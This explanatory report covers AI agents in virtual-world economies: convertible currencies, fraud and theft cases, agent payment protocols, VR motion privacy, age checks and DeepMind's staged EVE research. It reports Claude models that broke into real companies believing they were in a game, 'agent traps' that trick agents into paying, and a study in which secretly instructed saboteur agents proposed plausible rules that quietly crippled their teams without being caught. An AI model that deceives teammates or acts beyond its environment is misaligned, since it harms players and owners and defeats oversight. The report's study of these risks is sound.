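The reminder's effect fades, which is also a reason not to rely on one sentence at the start of a long run. The longest of Anthropic's incidents lasted 34 hours. Permission to give up may also help. In another set of reruns, the researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model ended the task every time within four turns of finding its target gone, before it needed to guess whether the rest of the internet was real.

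## What changes when game money can be exchanged for real money?

When people can exchange game money for dollars, an agent can cost somebody real money even if it knows it is in a game. If it steals a sword that sells for $200, the sword's owner is $200 poorer. The Claude models that broke into real companies, by contrast, were mistaken about where they were. Exchangeable money also attracts thieves who have no interest in playing, and it lets an agent's owner earn an income from what the agent collects.

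### Closed and convertible currencies

Players can spend a closed currency only inside the game, but they can exchange a convertible one for real money. Second Life, a virtual world that Linden Lab opened in 2003, has a convertible currency, the Linden dollar. Residents earn Linden dollars by selling clothes or renting out land, and can sell them for US dollars on an exchange that Linden Lab runs. The exchange rate floats but has stayed fairly close to 250 Linden dollars per US dollar for much of its history. When Ginko Financial, a bank that a resident ran inside Second Life, collapsed in 2007, depositors lost savings they could otherwise have exchanged for US dollars. Linden Lab then barred residents without a real-world licence from paying interest on deposits.

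Players of Counter-Strike, a shooting game from Valve, collect skins, which are decorative designs for weapons. They can sell skins to one another on Steam, Valve's online shop, for credit that they can spend only there. The game has no official way to cash out, but outside websites pay cash for skins.

Such sites form a grey market, where people sell game goods without the operator's approval. Typically, the buyer pays the website by card, the seller hands over the goods in the game, and the website releases the payment to the seller. The game records only a gift between two players. A currency is therefore closed in practice only if players can't transfer it. An operator can tie every item to one account, but then players can't lend items to friends, and people can still sell the whole account.

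Blockchain games are designed to let players sell their goods for real money. In Axie Infinity, players breed and battle cartoon creatures. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, records who owns each creature and coin. Players hold these in wallets that the studio doesn't control and can sell them on exchanges unconnected to the game.

| World | Official way to cash out | Who can block a sale |
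|---|---|---|
| Second Life | Linden Lab's exchange | Linden Lab |
| Counter-Strike | None | Valve, by preventing transfers between players |
| Axie Infinity | Any exchange that accepts its tokens | The exchange, but not usually the studio |

According to bit-tech's *Valve blocks CS:GO key resale* (2019), the UK's Gambling Commission held that paid boxes with random prizes fell outside its remit unless there was an official way to turn the prizes into money. A player who sells a rare skin for cash on an outside website may see little difference between that and an official sale.

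### Stolen money and Counter-Strike keys

Counter-Strike players could earn locked cases by playing, but had to buy a key to open one. Valve also let them resell keys. All keys were alike and easy to sell, and WIN.gg describes them as a form of currency across the Steam market.

This made keys useful to criminals, who could buy them with stolen card details, sell them to ordinary players and end up with money that seemed to come from trading in a game. As Game Developer points out, the fraud took place outside Counter-Strike, and the criminals used the game only to cash out.

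On 28 October 2019, Valve stopped players from trading or reselling newly bought keys. In a statement quoted by Vice, the company said it believed that "nearly all key purchases that end up being traded or sold" came from fraud. Vice overstated this in its headline as nearly all small purchases in the game. Valve did not make the claim about keys that players bought and used themselves, and it did not estimate how much money was involved.

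Valve's change stopped players from trading newly bought keys, but older keys and skins remained tradable. Criminals could therefore switch to skins, although these are less convenient because their prices vary.

### The Ronin theft

The largest theft from a game's economy, that of Axie Infinity, didn't involve playing the game. Axie Infinity ran on a blockchain called Ronin. Players brought money in by depositing cryptocurrency on Ethereum, a much larger blockchain, and receiving a matching amount on Ronin. The system connecting the two, called a bridge, held everyone's deposits in one place.

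Withdrawals from the Ronin bridge needed approval from at least five of nine computers. Each computer signed with a private key, a secret code that proves who is signing. Ronin's operators reported that attackers had obtained five of these keys. The attackers used them to forge withdrawals on 23 March 2022, according to Blockworks' *North Korean Hackers Responsible for Last Month's Ronin Theft, FBI Confirms*. The theft became public only on 29 March.

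The FBI put the loss at $620 million and blamed the Lazarus Group and APT38, hackers connected to the North Korean government (UPI, 2022). *Now we know who's behind one of the largest crypto heists* (Daniel, 2022) gives $615 million, and Blockworks gives $625 million. The figures probably differ because the price of cryptocurrency changes constantly.

The US Treasury added the thieves' Ethereum address to its sanctions list, so US companies could no longer deal with it. But the thieves had already sent part of the money through Tornado Cash, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Axie Infinity's Ronin Network* (2022). Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools many people's cryptocurrency to hide where each payment came from.

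Valve could stop the trade in new keys with one update, but Axie Infinity's studio could not take back coins that had left its system. The studio later raised money to reimburse its users. Players could have done little to protect their deposits, however carefully they guarded their own accounts.

### When would a farm of AI agents pay?

Neither the key fraud nor the Ronin theft needed AI agents. Agents could make a third activity much more common. Farming means repeating a dull task, such as mining ore, to collect goods for sale. People have done this for money for decades, sometimes with simple bots. Whether an agent can do it profitably depends on this sum:

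profit per hour = items × price × (1 − fee) − model cost − (chance of a ban × loss per ban)

The loss per ban includes the cost of a new account and any unsold goods in the old one. Suppose an agent collects 200 pieces of ore an hour and sells them for one cent each.

| Item | Dollars per agent-hour |
|---|---|
| Sales | 2.00 |
| Sales after a 15% fee | 1.70 |
| Expected loss from bans (1% chance per hour, $20 per ban) | 0.20 |
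| Left to pay for the model | 1.50 |

The four Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon in Minecraft cost about $4.77 per agent-hour at the introductory price and $9.55 at the standard price. At these rates, the farm would lose $3.27 or $8.05 an hour. To break even, it would need the model's cost to fall by 69% from the introductory price or 84% from the standard one.

Other agents have cost more. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests a way for agents to store memories as files, reports that single attempts on the dragon with Claude Opus 5 cost $108 to $969. The attempts lasted up to 14 hours, so even the cheapest cost at least $7.71 an hour. All 48 of the study's dragon runs used up their budgets.

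However, killing a dragon takes far more thought than mining ore. Faldor and colleagues report about 24,000 model calls before the win, or roughly 220 per agent-hour. The agents kept writing new programs, which ran for a median of only 33.5 seconds. A farming agent could write one program and let it repeat the same task all day. If an agent worked for an hour on a program that then farmed for ten hours without the model, the model would cost about 48 cents per hour of farming. The farm in the example would then make about $1 an hour if prices did not fall.

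A program like that is an ordinary bot, and studios have fought bots for decades. But the agent can also write a new bot for each game and repair it after an update. It might even answer a moderator who asks whether anybody is at the keyboard.

Studios can still make farming unprofitable. If the chance of a ban in the example rose from 1% to 10% an hour, the expected loss would be $2.00 an hour, more than the farm earns after fees, so the farm would lose money even if the model were free. Farmers also lower their own income by competing with one another. If extra supply halved the price of ore, the example farm would have only 65 cents an hour left for the model, and ordinary players who had saved up ore would lose half its value.

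### How permeable should an agent economy be?

In the simulated towns of Emergence World, agents stole credits from one another, but the credits had no value outside the simulation. If the credits could be exchanged for real money, the same behavior would be theft from the agents' owners. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting economies in which agents trade by whether somebody designed them or they arose on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily value and disturbances pass between them and the human economy. Earlier examples cover all four combinations of designed or spontaneous origin and high or low permeability, although people do most of the trading in Second Life and Counter-Strike.

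| Origin | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Credits in Emergence World | Linden dollars in Second Life |
| Arose by itself | Food rationing in the 50-agent Minecraft colony | Cash sales of Counter-Strike skins |

Tomašev and colleagues expect a huge and highly permeable agent economy to arise without a plan unless people intervene. They warn that a crash could spread. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs apparently set off a sudden collapse in share prices by reacting to one another faster than people could intervene. They also warn that inequality could grow, because people who can afford better agents would get better deals, earn more and be able to buy still better agents.

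One proposed remedy is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money, which would partly protect the human economy from a crash among agents. The proposal wouldn't seal the agent economy off completely, since that would make it useless.

An agent currency could also settle conflicts between users. Suppose two people's assistants want the same hotel room. One gives way, receives some of the other's currency, and uses it to outbid somebody in a later conflict that matters more to its user. If every user starts with the same amount, wealth doesn't decide who wins. Tomašev and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. By his test, an outcome is fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

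Another proposal, "mission economies", would reward agents for work towards a public goal, such as running a university's energy grid efficiently. To support this, agents would carry signed digital certificates of their record, and monitoring programs would freeze suspicious payments and pass the hardest cases to people. A check that each account belongs to a different human would stop one person from collecting many shares.

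Tomašev and colleagues raise several objections themselves. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly even with the same budget, and an auction among agents leaves out people without agents. Somebody has to choose the public mission, and agents may find ways to collect the reward without doing the useful work.

Agents need to pay one another, so their currency must be transferable, and anything transferable can be sold for cash on a grey market outside the official exchange. The problem would be worse if the currency bought computing time, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest it might, because computing time already has a price in dollars. Checking that each account belongs to a human wouldn't prevent people from renting out their accounts.

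Tomašev and colleagues also argue that no single actor can control how permeable an economy is. This seems right for agents that trade across the open internet, but Valve changed the permeability of its own market in a day. A game with one operator is therefore a better place to test their ideas. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised pilots but doesn't include one. All seven authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Google launched a payment system for agents the month the paper came out.

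### How an agent can pay

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it a wallet, an account from which it can send money directly. Whoever controls a blockchain wallet's private key can spend everything in it, and nobody can reverse the payments, so the only certain limit on spending is the amount in the wallet.

x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in 2025, lets programs pay for things on the web. It takes its name from code 402, "Payment Required", which web standards have long reserved but websites rarely used. When an agent requests a paid page or service, the server replies with this code, a price and an address to pay. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount, usually in a digital coin worth one dollar, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached. The server checks the payment and delivers.

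The signature fixes the amount and the recipient, so the seller can't take more. But x402 itself doesn't limit how many payments an agent makes, or check whether they are sensible. The owner has to set such limits in the wallet.

Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, an agent's owner signs a mandate, a tamper-evident record of what the agent may buy. If she is present, she signs the exact basket and price. Otherwise she signs conditions in advance, such as a limit of $100 for a ticket to a certain concert. The seller and the payment company can check the mandate, which also serves as evidence in a dispute.

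| Method | What the owner approves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| x402 with a plain wallet | The money she puts in | Any number of bad purchases, until the wallet is empty |
| AP2, owner present | The exact basket and price | Whether the goods are as described |
| AP2, owner absent | Conditions, such as a maximum price | Bad purchases that meet the conditions |

Suppose Maria's agent is building a castle on a public server, and she gives it a wallet containing $20 to buy materials. A stranger persuades the agent to spend all $20 on a chest of dirt, but can't reach her bank account. A mandate to buy a stack of quartz for at most $5 would have cut the loss further, if the software enforced it. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "agent traps", web pages and other content that people build to make agents spend money or reveal information. Neither the wallet nor the mandate stops a trap from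 fooling an agent, but both can limit how much it pays.

### EVE Frontier

In EVE Frontier, players can program structures called Smart Assemblies, such as gates and storage units. The owner of a gate could charge a toll, for example, or let only friends through. These programs run on a blockchain, so a structure can handle tokens that exist outside the game.

Google has bought a minority stake in the studio that makes EVE Frontier, a game that Engadget's *Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online* calls "likely-doomed". Moufarek and Bolton want to study agents there because players can change the game's rules, so the agents would have to adapt. Their article doesn't mention the game's blockchain or tradable assets. It also doesn't say whether agents will own structures or hold tokens, or who would keep what an agent earned.

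DeepMind plans to use EVE Frontier before it considers the live EVE Online. EVE Online lets players buy game money indirectly but forbids them to sell it for cash, so its economy is officially closed. If the tokens in EVE Frontier have a market price, agents would first enter the game with the stronger financial link to the outside world.

Agents could also exploit programmable structures. If a careless owner writes a gate that sometimes refunds the toll twice, an agent that reads code well could find the fault and drain its tokens. The owner would lose those tokens, whereas the map errors that helped GPT-6 Astra in World of Warcraft caused no one a loss. DeepMind and the studio could avoid this risk by giving agents a separate copy of the game with tokens that no exchange accepts.

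### Rules for money going in

EU consumer authorities have concentrated on players who buy game money. *The Consumer Protection Cooperation Network's Key Principles on In-game Virtual Currencies* (CPC Network, 2025) sets out seven non-binding principles. The Dutch and Norwegian authorities led the work (European Commission, 2025). The principles apply to currency that players buy with real money and spend in the game, and exclude cryptocurrencies and money that players can only earn by playing.

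Suppose a game sells coins only in packs of 500 for €6.49, and a sword costs 750 coins. A player who wants the sword must buy two packs for €12.98, which leaves her with 250 coins she didn't want. The principles ask studios to show the sword's price in euros, let her choose how many coins to buy, and let her return unused coins within 14 days. Other principles cover fair contract terms and the protection of vulnerable players, especially children.

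On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to make some of this binding in the Digital Fairness Act. Article 14 would require traders to show the real-money value of items they sell for paid virtual currency (WH Partners, *The Proposed Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Paid currencies would be off by default for minors until a parent approved them. A breach would count as unfair in itself, so authorities would not have to show that it had influenced anybody's decision (National Law Review, *The Digital Fairness Act*). A parallel proposal would allow the Commission to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. Lewis Silkin's *Come On Now, Play Fair* (2026) describes both proposals.

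The games industry objects to the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act. In PocketGamer.biz's *Finnish and German games associations warn EU Digital Fairness Act could hurt*, the Finnish association argues that showing euro values whenever players spend game money could confuse them. This is hard to accept, since players need to know the price in euros. Its stronger complaint is that the proposal assumes every game not rated 18 is meant for children, which would extend the rules for minors to many games that mostly adults play. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the act enters into force.

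### Rules for money coming out

US rules on money transmission apply when game money can be exchanged for real money. In guidance from March 2013, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, calls a virtual currency convertible if it has an equivalent value in real currency or acts as a substitute for it. Someone who obtains such a currency to buy goods for themselves is a user and has no special duties. A business that issues and redeems it, or exchanges it for other money, generally counts as a money transmitter. It must register, keep records, run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions. Linden Lab set up a subsidiary, Tilia, to handle payments under such rules.

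FinCEN's guidance of May 2019 applies the same tests to software that accepts and passes on value automatically, so a business can't avoid them by automating the exchange. The tests are harder to apply to tradable items. Players have used keys as a currency, but a weapon skin is not obviously one, and Valve doesn't redeem skins for cash. Outside websites that pay cash for skins are easier to classify as exchangers, but they may operate from another country.

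### Rules for agents that buy

Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act covers agents that spend their owners' money, which neither FinCEN's guidance nor the 2025 EU principles do. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a consumer first using an agent would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some, such as those above a certain price, or none. She could change this choice at any time and would keep her consumer rights even if the agent bought something without asking. These choices resemble AP2's two kinds of mandate, except that an owner could also set no conditions at all.

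If the agent's provider received a payment for suggesting a purchase, the agent would have to disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm. This requirement would help a player whose assistant recommended a skin because the seller paid a commission. It would not cover a persuasive AI shopkeeper in the game, because the shopkeeper sells for the game's maker rather than buying for the player.

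## How do virtual worlds expose or disguise real identities?

When a player buys game money, the payment ties her character to a bank card and therefore to her name. Her log-in, her voice and the way she moves can also identify her, although other players see only an invented name and an avatar. That name and avatar can also hide a program, an adult playing as a child, or one person running fifty characters that seem to be strangers. An operator that checks identities to stop this has to collect more of the data that can expose its players.

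### From a game account to a name

Suppose Maria plays under the name Quartzfox. If she signs in through another company, such as Google, that company sends the game a permanent identifier for her and often her email address. Anyone who obtains the records of two services she joined this way may be able to match her accounts. When she buys coins, the payment company receives her name and card details, and the game's operator stores a receipt number with her account. The operator may never see the full card number, but the police, or a thief with both sets of records, can use the receipt number to identify her.

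Maria's voice can identify her without any records from the game. Anyone in the same voice channel can record her, and software can turn the recording into a voiceprint, a set of numbers that describes how she sounds. The software can then compare the voiceprint with her voice in a video she posted under her own name.

Maria can avoid most of this with a separate email address, a prepaid card and a muted microphone. In virtual reality she would also have to disguise how she moves.

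### How movement identifies a player

A VR system measures the position and angle of the headset and both hand controllers 60 to 144 times a second. A multiplayer game sends these measurements to its server and on to other players, whose devices need them to draw the player's avatar. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested whether the measurements can identify one person among tens of thousands.

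The researchers used Beat Saber, a game in which players cut flying blocks in time to music. Players who install an add-on called BeatLeader upload a recording of their movements with each score, so others can check that the score is genuine. They obtained almost 2.7 million of these recordings from 55,541 players.

For each block, their program took the second before the cut and the second after it. It calculated the lowest, highest, average and median values of every head and hand measurement, and how much each measurement varied, which gave 105 numbers per second. It then added 22 facts about the block and the cut, such as the angle of the blade, for a total of 232 numbers per cut. A model made of many decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, learned each player's habits from 150 cuts, or about five minutes of play.

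A single model for all the players would have needed nearly 4 terabytes of memory. The researchers therefore trained ten models on about 5,500 players each, regrouped the players, trained ten more models and combined their predictions. They trained a few more models to distinguish players whom the others tended to confuse. The test sessions were separate from the training sessions and nearly always took place on a different day.

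| Length of movement | Correct player identified |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48% |
| 10 seconds | 73% |
| 1 minute | 93% |
| 100 seconds | 94% |

The models identified players with at least 100 recordings more than 99.5% of the time, probably because practice makes people's movements more consistent. A random guess would have a 1 in 55,541 chance of being right. Movement supplied 74% of the information the models used, and body measurements such as height and arm length supplied 23%.

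The models can recognize only players they were trained on, so a stranger couldn't use them to name just anyone in VR. The training data included five minutes of movements from every player in the test, and given a newcomer, the models would still have picked one of those players. They also match a recording to an account, not a name, but if Maria had ever uploaded a score under her own name, Quartzfox's movements could lead to her. Nair and colleagues caution that the method may not work as well in other games. Beat Saber makes comparison unusually easy because everyone repeats the same action.

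### Later studies and defences

Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of movement data. Of the 62 that study attacks, 49 concern recognising people, so the general finding that movement can identify people no longer depends on one study. The exact accuracy is harder to confirm because it depends on how many people the model has to choose from. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance with two candidates but far better than chance with 55,000. The studies of defences used between 4 and 56,082 people, with a median of 61. Ibragimov and colleagues therefore call for earlier work to be repeated under common conditions.

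Another player can film an avatar and reconstruct the movements from the video, so an attacker doesn't need to break into anything. The same kind of model, trained with different labels, can estimate a person's gender or state of health.

A defence can change the movements at three points. Maria could wear different shoes to alter her walk, her headset's software could distort the measurements before a game receives them, or a leaderboard could blur the recordings it stores. Only the first protects her from the headset's own maker, and just three of the 50 defence papers cover it. Distorting live movement can also spoil the game, since a player whose sword is slightly out of place will miss blocks. Only ten of the 30 papers on defences that affect live play include user trials.

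Many published defences may be weaker than they look. Suppose the software adds ten centimetres to Maria's height. This may fool an attacker who doesn't know about the change, but one who does can ignore her height and study her swing instead. Attackers who know about a defence consistently do better in the studies that tested them, but 26 of the 50 papers tested only attackers who didn't know. Players therefore can't yet rely on such software to keep them anonymous.

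### Roblox's age check

Movement data can expose players who want to stay anonymous. On Roblox, by contrast, some adults use anonymity to reach children. The company faces nearly 200 lawsuits from families who allege grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox faces Senate hearing as alleged grooming survivors testify*. At the Senate hearing on 17 November 2026, a former US Marine testified that when he was 11, an adult posing as a child offered him game money in exchange for photographs, then persuaded him to meet and abused him (Infobae, *Primera audiencia en el Senado sobre Roblox*, 2026).

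Roblox now requires an age check before anyone can chat. It began enforcing this in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in the first week of December 2025, and elsewhere in January 2026. The user points the device's camera at their face, and software from the company Persona estimates their age. Roblox (2025) promised that Persona would delete the images immediately after processing. The estimate determines whom the user can chat with inside a game, as Roblox explained in a response to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

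| Estimated age | Permitted chat partners, besides trusted friends |
|---|---|
| Under 9 | Nobody, or under-13s if a parent allows it |
| 9–12 | Under 16 |
| 13–15 | 9 to 17 |
| 16–17 | 13 to 24 |
| 18 or over | 16 or over |

Roblox (2026) reports a mean absolute error of 1.4 years for users under 18, from tests by the Age Check Certification Scheme, a UK testing body. This is the average distance between the estimated and the real age, in either direction:

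mean absolute error = sum of |estimated age − real age| ÷ number of people

An average error of 1.4 years can include much larger mistakes. For example, the average would be 1.4 if the estimates for five children were wrong by 0, 0, 1, 1 and 5 years. Even a typical mistake could put a 12-year-old in the 13–15 group, where 17-year-olds can chat with her. Errors about adults matter most for grooming, because an adult whom the software takes for 15 can talk to nine-year-olds, but the figure covers only under-18s.

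Some people avoid the age estimate. Roblox acknowledges that users can borrow someone else's account or share a device with a sibling. It looks for behaviour that doesn't fit the estimated age and may then ask for another check. Khari James, a lawyer at the US National Center on Sexual Exploitation, told the senators that predators could buy accounts that had already passed, and that the makers of individual games can build chat features that escape Roblox's controls. Limits on contact with strangers may not protect a child from an adult they already trust. Another witness said that the man who befriended him when he was 12 was a game developer so well known that Roblox had sold a toy of his avatar.

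Both witnesses described events from before the check existed, so their cases show why it might be needed but not whether it works. *Roblox vows to make changes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after the check had become compulsory, Australia's online safety regulator found that Roblox still let adults contact children. Roblox calls the accusations against it misleading and says that it blocks images in chat and monitors conversations. In *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026), Ofcom credits Roblox with "significant grooming protections" but says it is still evaluating their effect. Roblox told Ofcom that it was also still assessing this.

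### The Discord breach

In October 2025 Discord, a chat service that many players use alongside their games, disclosed that an intruder had accessed data held by a customer service contractor. The data included photographs of identity documents, such as passports and driving licences, from about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photographs to review appeals about users' ages.

The breach shows a weakness in age checks that seem to collect very little data. A face scan that the company deletes at once leaves nothing to steal, but people appeal when the scan gets their age wrong, and they often settle the appeal with an identity document. Roblox also lets users correct their age with one. As a made-up example, if 10 million people took a face check and 1% of them appealed with a document, the company or its contractors would handle 100,000 documents. Better age estimates would also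 protect privacy, as would deleting each document as soon as somebody has checked it.

A game doesn't need to see a user's identity document if a bank or digital identity service confirms the user's age and sends back only a yes or no. *Determining User Age* (2026), a summary by the law firm TLT, reports that Ofcom lists four methods that can reliably show whether someone is 16: bank checks, digital identity services, photo ID and face estimation. But some 16- and 17-year-olds would first need to get photo ID, since several methods require it or fall back on it.

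The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch calls the UK's plans for more age checks "a national ID system by the back door" in Cybernews' *UK social media ban could expand online age checks*. The criticism applies more to a system that stores copies of passports than to one that only receives a yes or no about a user's age. Even with a yes-or-no check, the user has to trust the bank or identity service not to keep a list of the sites that asked.

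Stolen identity documents can expose people to fraud for years, but grooming can end in physical abuse. Requiring an identity check before strangers can chat therefore seems justified in a world with many children, provided the check keeps as little data as possible. The case is weaker for a small game, which could turn off private chat between strangers and collect no identity data.

### Many accounts with one owner

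Running several accounts to gain influence, which security researchers call a Sybil attack, used to take a lot of work because somebody had to play each character and remember what it had told everyone. An AI agent can do both. If a person spent five minutes a day on each false friendship, she could maintain 36 in three hours a day. If an agent sent each friend ten messages a day at a hypothetical price of one cent each, it could maintain a thousand for $100 a day.

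Votes are the simplest target for someone with several accounts. If the players on a server vote 65 to 55 against a new rule, someone with 11 extra accounts can reverse the result. In a market, one person can use several accounts to trade a sword back and forth at a rising price until an outsider believes it is valuable, or to praise a dishonest seller.

Friendship is harder to protect because there is no count to check. One visitor to Cluster was sad to part from the mascot Go-chan, which had "AI" on its nameplate. An agent without such a label could maintain a friendship for months before asking for money or a password. An adult could also have an agent play a child and talk to hundreds of children at once, with other false accounts vouching for it. The survivors at the Senate hearing described human offenders, so this risk is inferred from what agents can do. The EU's requirement to disclose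 AI characters offers little protection here, because someone who intends to deceive won't comply.

### Three ways to check who is behind an account

| Remedy | What it proves | What it reveals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that an account belongs to one person | A distinct human obtained the account | A face, iris or document to whoever issues the proof | The human sells the account or lets an agent use it |
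| Registered identity for an agent | Who answers for the agent | The operator's name, at least to the registry | Dishonest operators don't register |
| Behavioural bot detection | Nothing for certain, only that the play looks automated | Every player's habits | It accuses people and misses agents that play like them |

Proof that an account belongs to one person, often called proof of personhood, starts with an issuer that enrols each human once. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises with a purpose-built device. The person's phone then stores a secret. When she joins a virtual world, the phone calculates a code:

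code = scramble(secret, name of the world)

The scrambling can't be reversed, so nobody can recover the secret from the code. A person always gets the same code in the same world, which lets the operator refuse her a second account. In another world she gets a different code, so the two operators can't use the codes to match her accounts. With a suitable cryptographic proof, she can also show that her secret belongs to somebody on the issuer's list without revealing who she is.

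Roblox's age check can't detect the same adult verifying fifty accounts if Persona, which runs the check, deletes each image immediately and keeps nothing derived from it. Deleting the images protects users' privacy, but it leaves Persona with nothing to compare new faces against.

Proof of personhood makes cheating more expensive but doesn't prevent it. If people sold verified accounts for $20 each, reversing the vote in the example would cost $220, which might deter a prankster but not somebody with money at stake. Requiring proof also excludes people who can't reach a scanner or refuse to use one.

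Registration links an agent to its operator. The operator registers and receives a secret key, the agent signs its log-in with that key, and the world checks the signature against the registry. Other players can then see that the character is an agent, and the world can ban all of an operator's agents at once. This suits companies with a reputation to protect, such as Google DeepMind in its planned EVE research. But registration doesn't show that an agent will behave well, since a stranger can still mislead it through chat. An agent that plays through the ordinary screen and keyboard, as SIMA 2 does, can also log in as a human instead of registering.

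Detecting bots by their behaviour needs no cooperation from the player. A program looks for signs such as identical reaction times or a character that is active day and night. Because most players are human, even a low error rate can flag many of them. Suppose 100 of a world's 10,000 accounts are bots, and the detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people. It will flag 90 bots and 99 people, so more than half of the flagged accounts will belong to innocent players.

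Detection also comes late. TLT reports Ofcom's point that guessing age from behaviour can't stop anyone from joining a service, because it works only after they have used it for a while. Likewise, a bot could vote before the detector had enough data to identify it. In VR, the movements that show whether a player is human may also identify the player. More than 100,000 people have uploaded recordings of their movements, according to *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (2026), so an agent's operator could copy a real person's movements.

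### The law on children's data and age checks

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that relies on consent to process a child's data needs a parent's consent until the child is 16, or younger if the member state has set a lower age, which must be at least 13. The regulation also counts behavioural characteristics as biometric data if technical processing of them allows someone to identify a person. Using movement data to recognise players would therefore generally require explicit consent or another specific exception, while using it to draw an avatar would not. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors, except the smallest companies, to protect minors' privacy and safety, but doesn't require them to collect extra data to find out who is a minor.

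In the UK, children can consent to data processing from age 13. Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required highly effective age checks on services that allow content such as pornography or the promotion of suicide. Roblox argues that this requirement doesn't apply to it and that its checks are voluntary. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted over 69 million checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

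The UK government also plans to ban many social media services for under-16s from spring 2027. Part of the plan covers games, according to the *Fact sheet* (2026) from DCMS, the UK's culture department. Strangers would no longer be able to contact under-16s in games, and such contact would be off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. Games may need these limits more once the ban starts. In a survey by the phone company EE, 42% of 11- to 15-year-olds planned to get around the restrictions, and TechRadar's *Ofcom reveals age-check methods for UK social media ban* notes that gaming sites are one place they could go.

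In the US, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's verifiable consent before a service collects personal information from a child under 13. It covers services aimed at children and services whose operators know a particular user is a child, so an operator that checks ages may take on duties it could previously avoid. Revised rules, which most companies had to follow by April 2026, add biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, facial templates and gait patterns to the definition of personal information. No general federal law requires games to check ages, though some states have their own age-check laws.

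## How can the harm from a linked world be limited, and who answers for it?

A studio can prevent most of the harm that agents might cause through a game by running them in a copy with no human players or links to outside systems. An agent there can't empty a wallet, befriend a child or break into a company. But the studio also can't learn how the agent would respond to a stranger who lies to it, or how players would respond to the agent. Each new link makes a test more realistic but gives the agent's mistakes another way to cause real harm. A cautious developer can add links one at a time, each only when the results from the last justify it.

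### Google DeepMind's steps into EVE Online

Google DeepMind has planned its research with Fenris Creations, the studio behind EVE Online, in this way. Moufarek and Bolton describe three steps, the last of which also includes EVE Vanguard, a first-person shooter set in the same universe.

| Step | Who could come to harm | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline copy of EVE Online | Nobody outside the research team | Whether agents can plan, remember and learn over months | How agents and players would treat each other |
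| EVE Frontier | Players of that game and owners of its tokens | Whether people accept agents, and whether agents keep the rules when people provoke them | Whether this would hold in a larger and older economy |
| Live EVE Online and EVE Vanguard | Thousands of players in one shared universe | Effects on real markets and alliances | Whether anyone could reverse those effects |

DeepMind runs the offline copy on a local server, and the research does not affect the server where people play, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio*. The offline copy is a good place to test an AI's memory. Scarr (2026) points out in *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test* that an AI character can sound convincing for five minutes, but remembering what a player did weeks ago is a different problem.

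Anthropic's Project EVE is an example of such research. Dutchcowboys' *Claude speelt zelfstandig online game en leert zelfs zijn teamgenoten te verraden* reports that Anthropic built a simulator that replays old buy and sell orders from EVE Online. Each agent started with 3 billion ISK, the game's currency. Over nine simulated two-week periods, Claude Fable 5 earned an average return of 43%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 earned about 4%. The agents made most of their money by buying cheaply and reselling at a small margin. They were much worse at predicting which goods would rise in price, and even the best model made a profit in only about half of those tests.

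In EVE Frontier, teams of four Claude agents had to gather materials, build a base and produce a large warship. One team finished the first major tasks within 12 hours without losing a ship, but no team completed the warship. The researchers then secretly told one agent in each team to sabotage the mission and warned the others that there might be a saboteur. One saboteur proposed that the team ignore any information more than two minutes old. The rule sounded careful but made nearly everything the team had learned useless. The other agents almost never identified the saboteur. The experiment shows that an agent brought in by a hostile player could do a lot of damage without attacking anyone. It doesn't show how often an agent would betray its team on its own, because the saboteurs were following instructions.

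### When is an agent ready for the next step?

Moufarek and Bolton say that capabilities must be "mature" before agents enter the live games, but they give no measurable criterion for moving from one step to the next. Capability alone is a poor test, since a skilled trader can do more damage to a market than a clumsy one.

A better criterion would count serious incidents, such as an agent cheating a player or acting outside the game. If none occurs in n hours of play, a standard statistical rule gives the highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

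highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 agent-hours without an incident, the true rate could still be 3 per 1,000 hours. Fifty agents playing around the clock would log 1,200 agent-hours a day, so the studio could face three or four incidents a day. This estimate assumes that the live game resembles the test, but players will probably try harder to trick agents that control more valuable assets.

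DeepMind also has a minority stake in the studio that will make this decision. It acquired the stake while the studio's management was buying the company back from its South Korean owner, Pearl Abyss, for $120 million. Fenris's chief executive, Hilmar Veigar Pétursson, said Google had invested "in the millions" of dollars, according to Engadget. A minority shareholder may not be able to rush the programme, but the stake is a good reason to publish a criterion in advance and let an outsider check the results.

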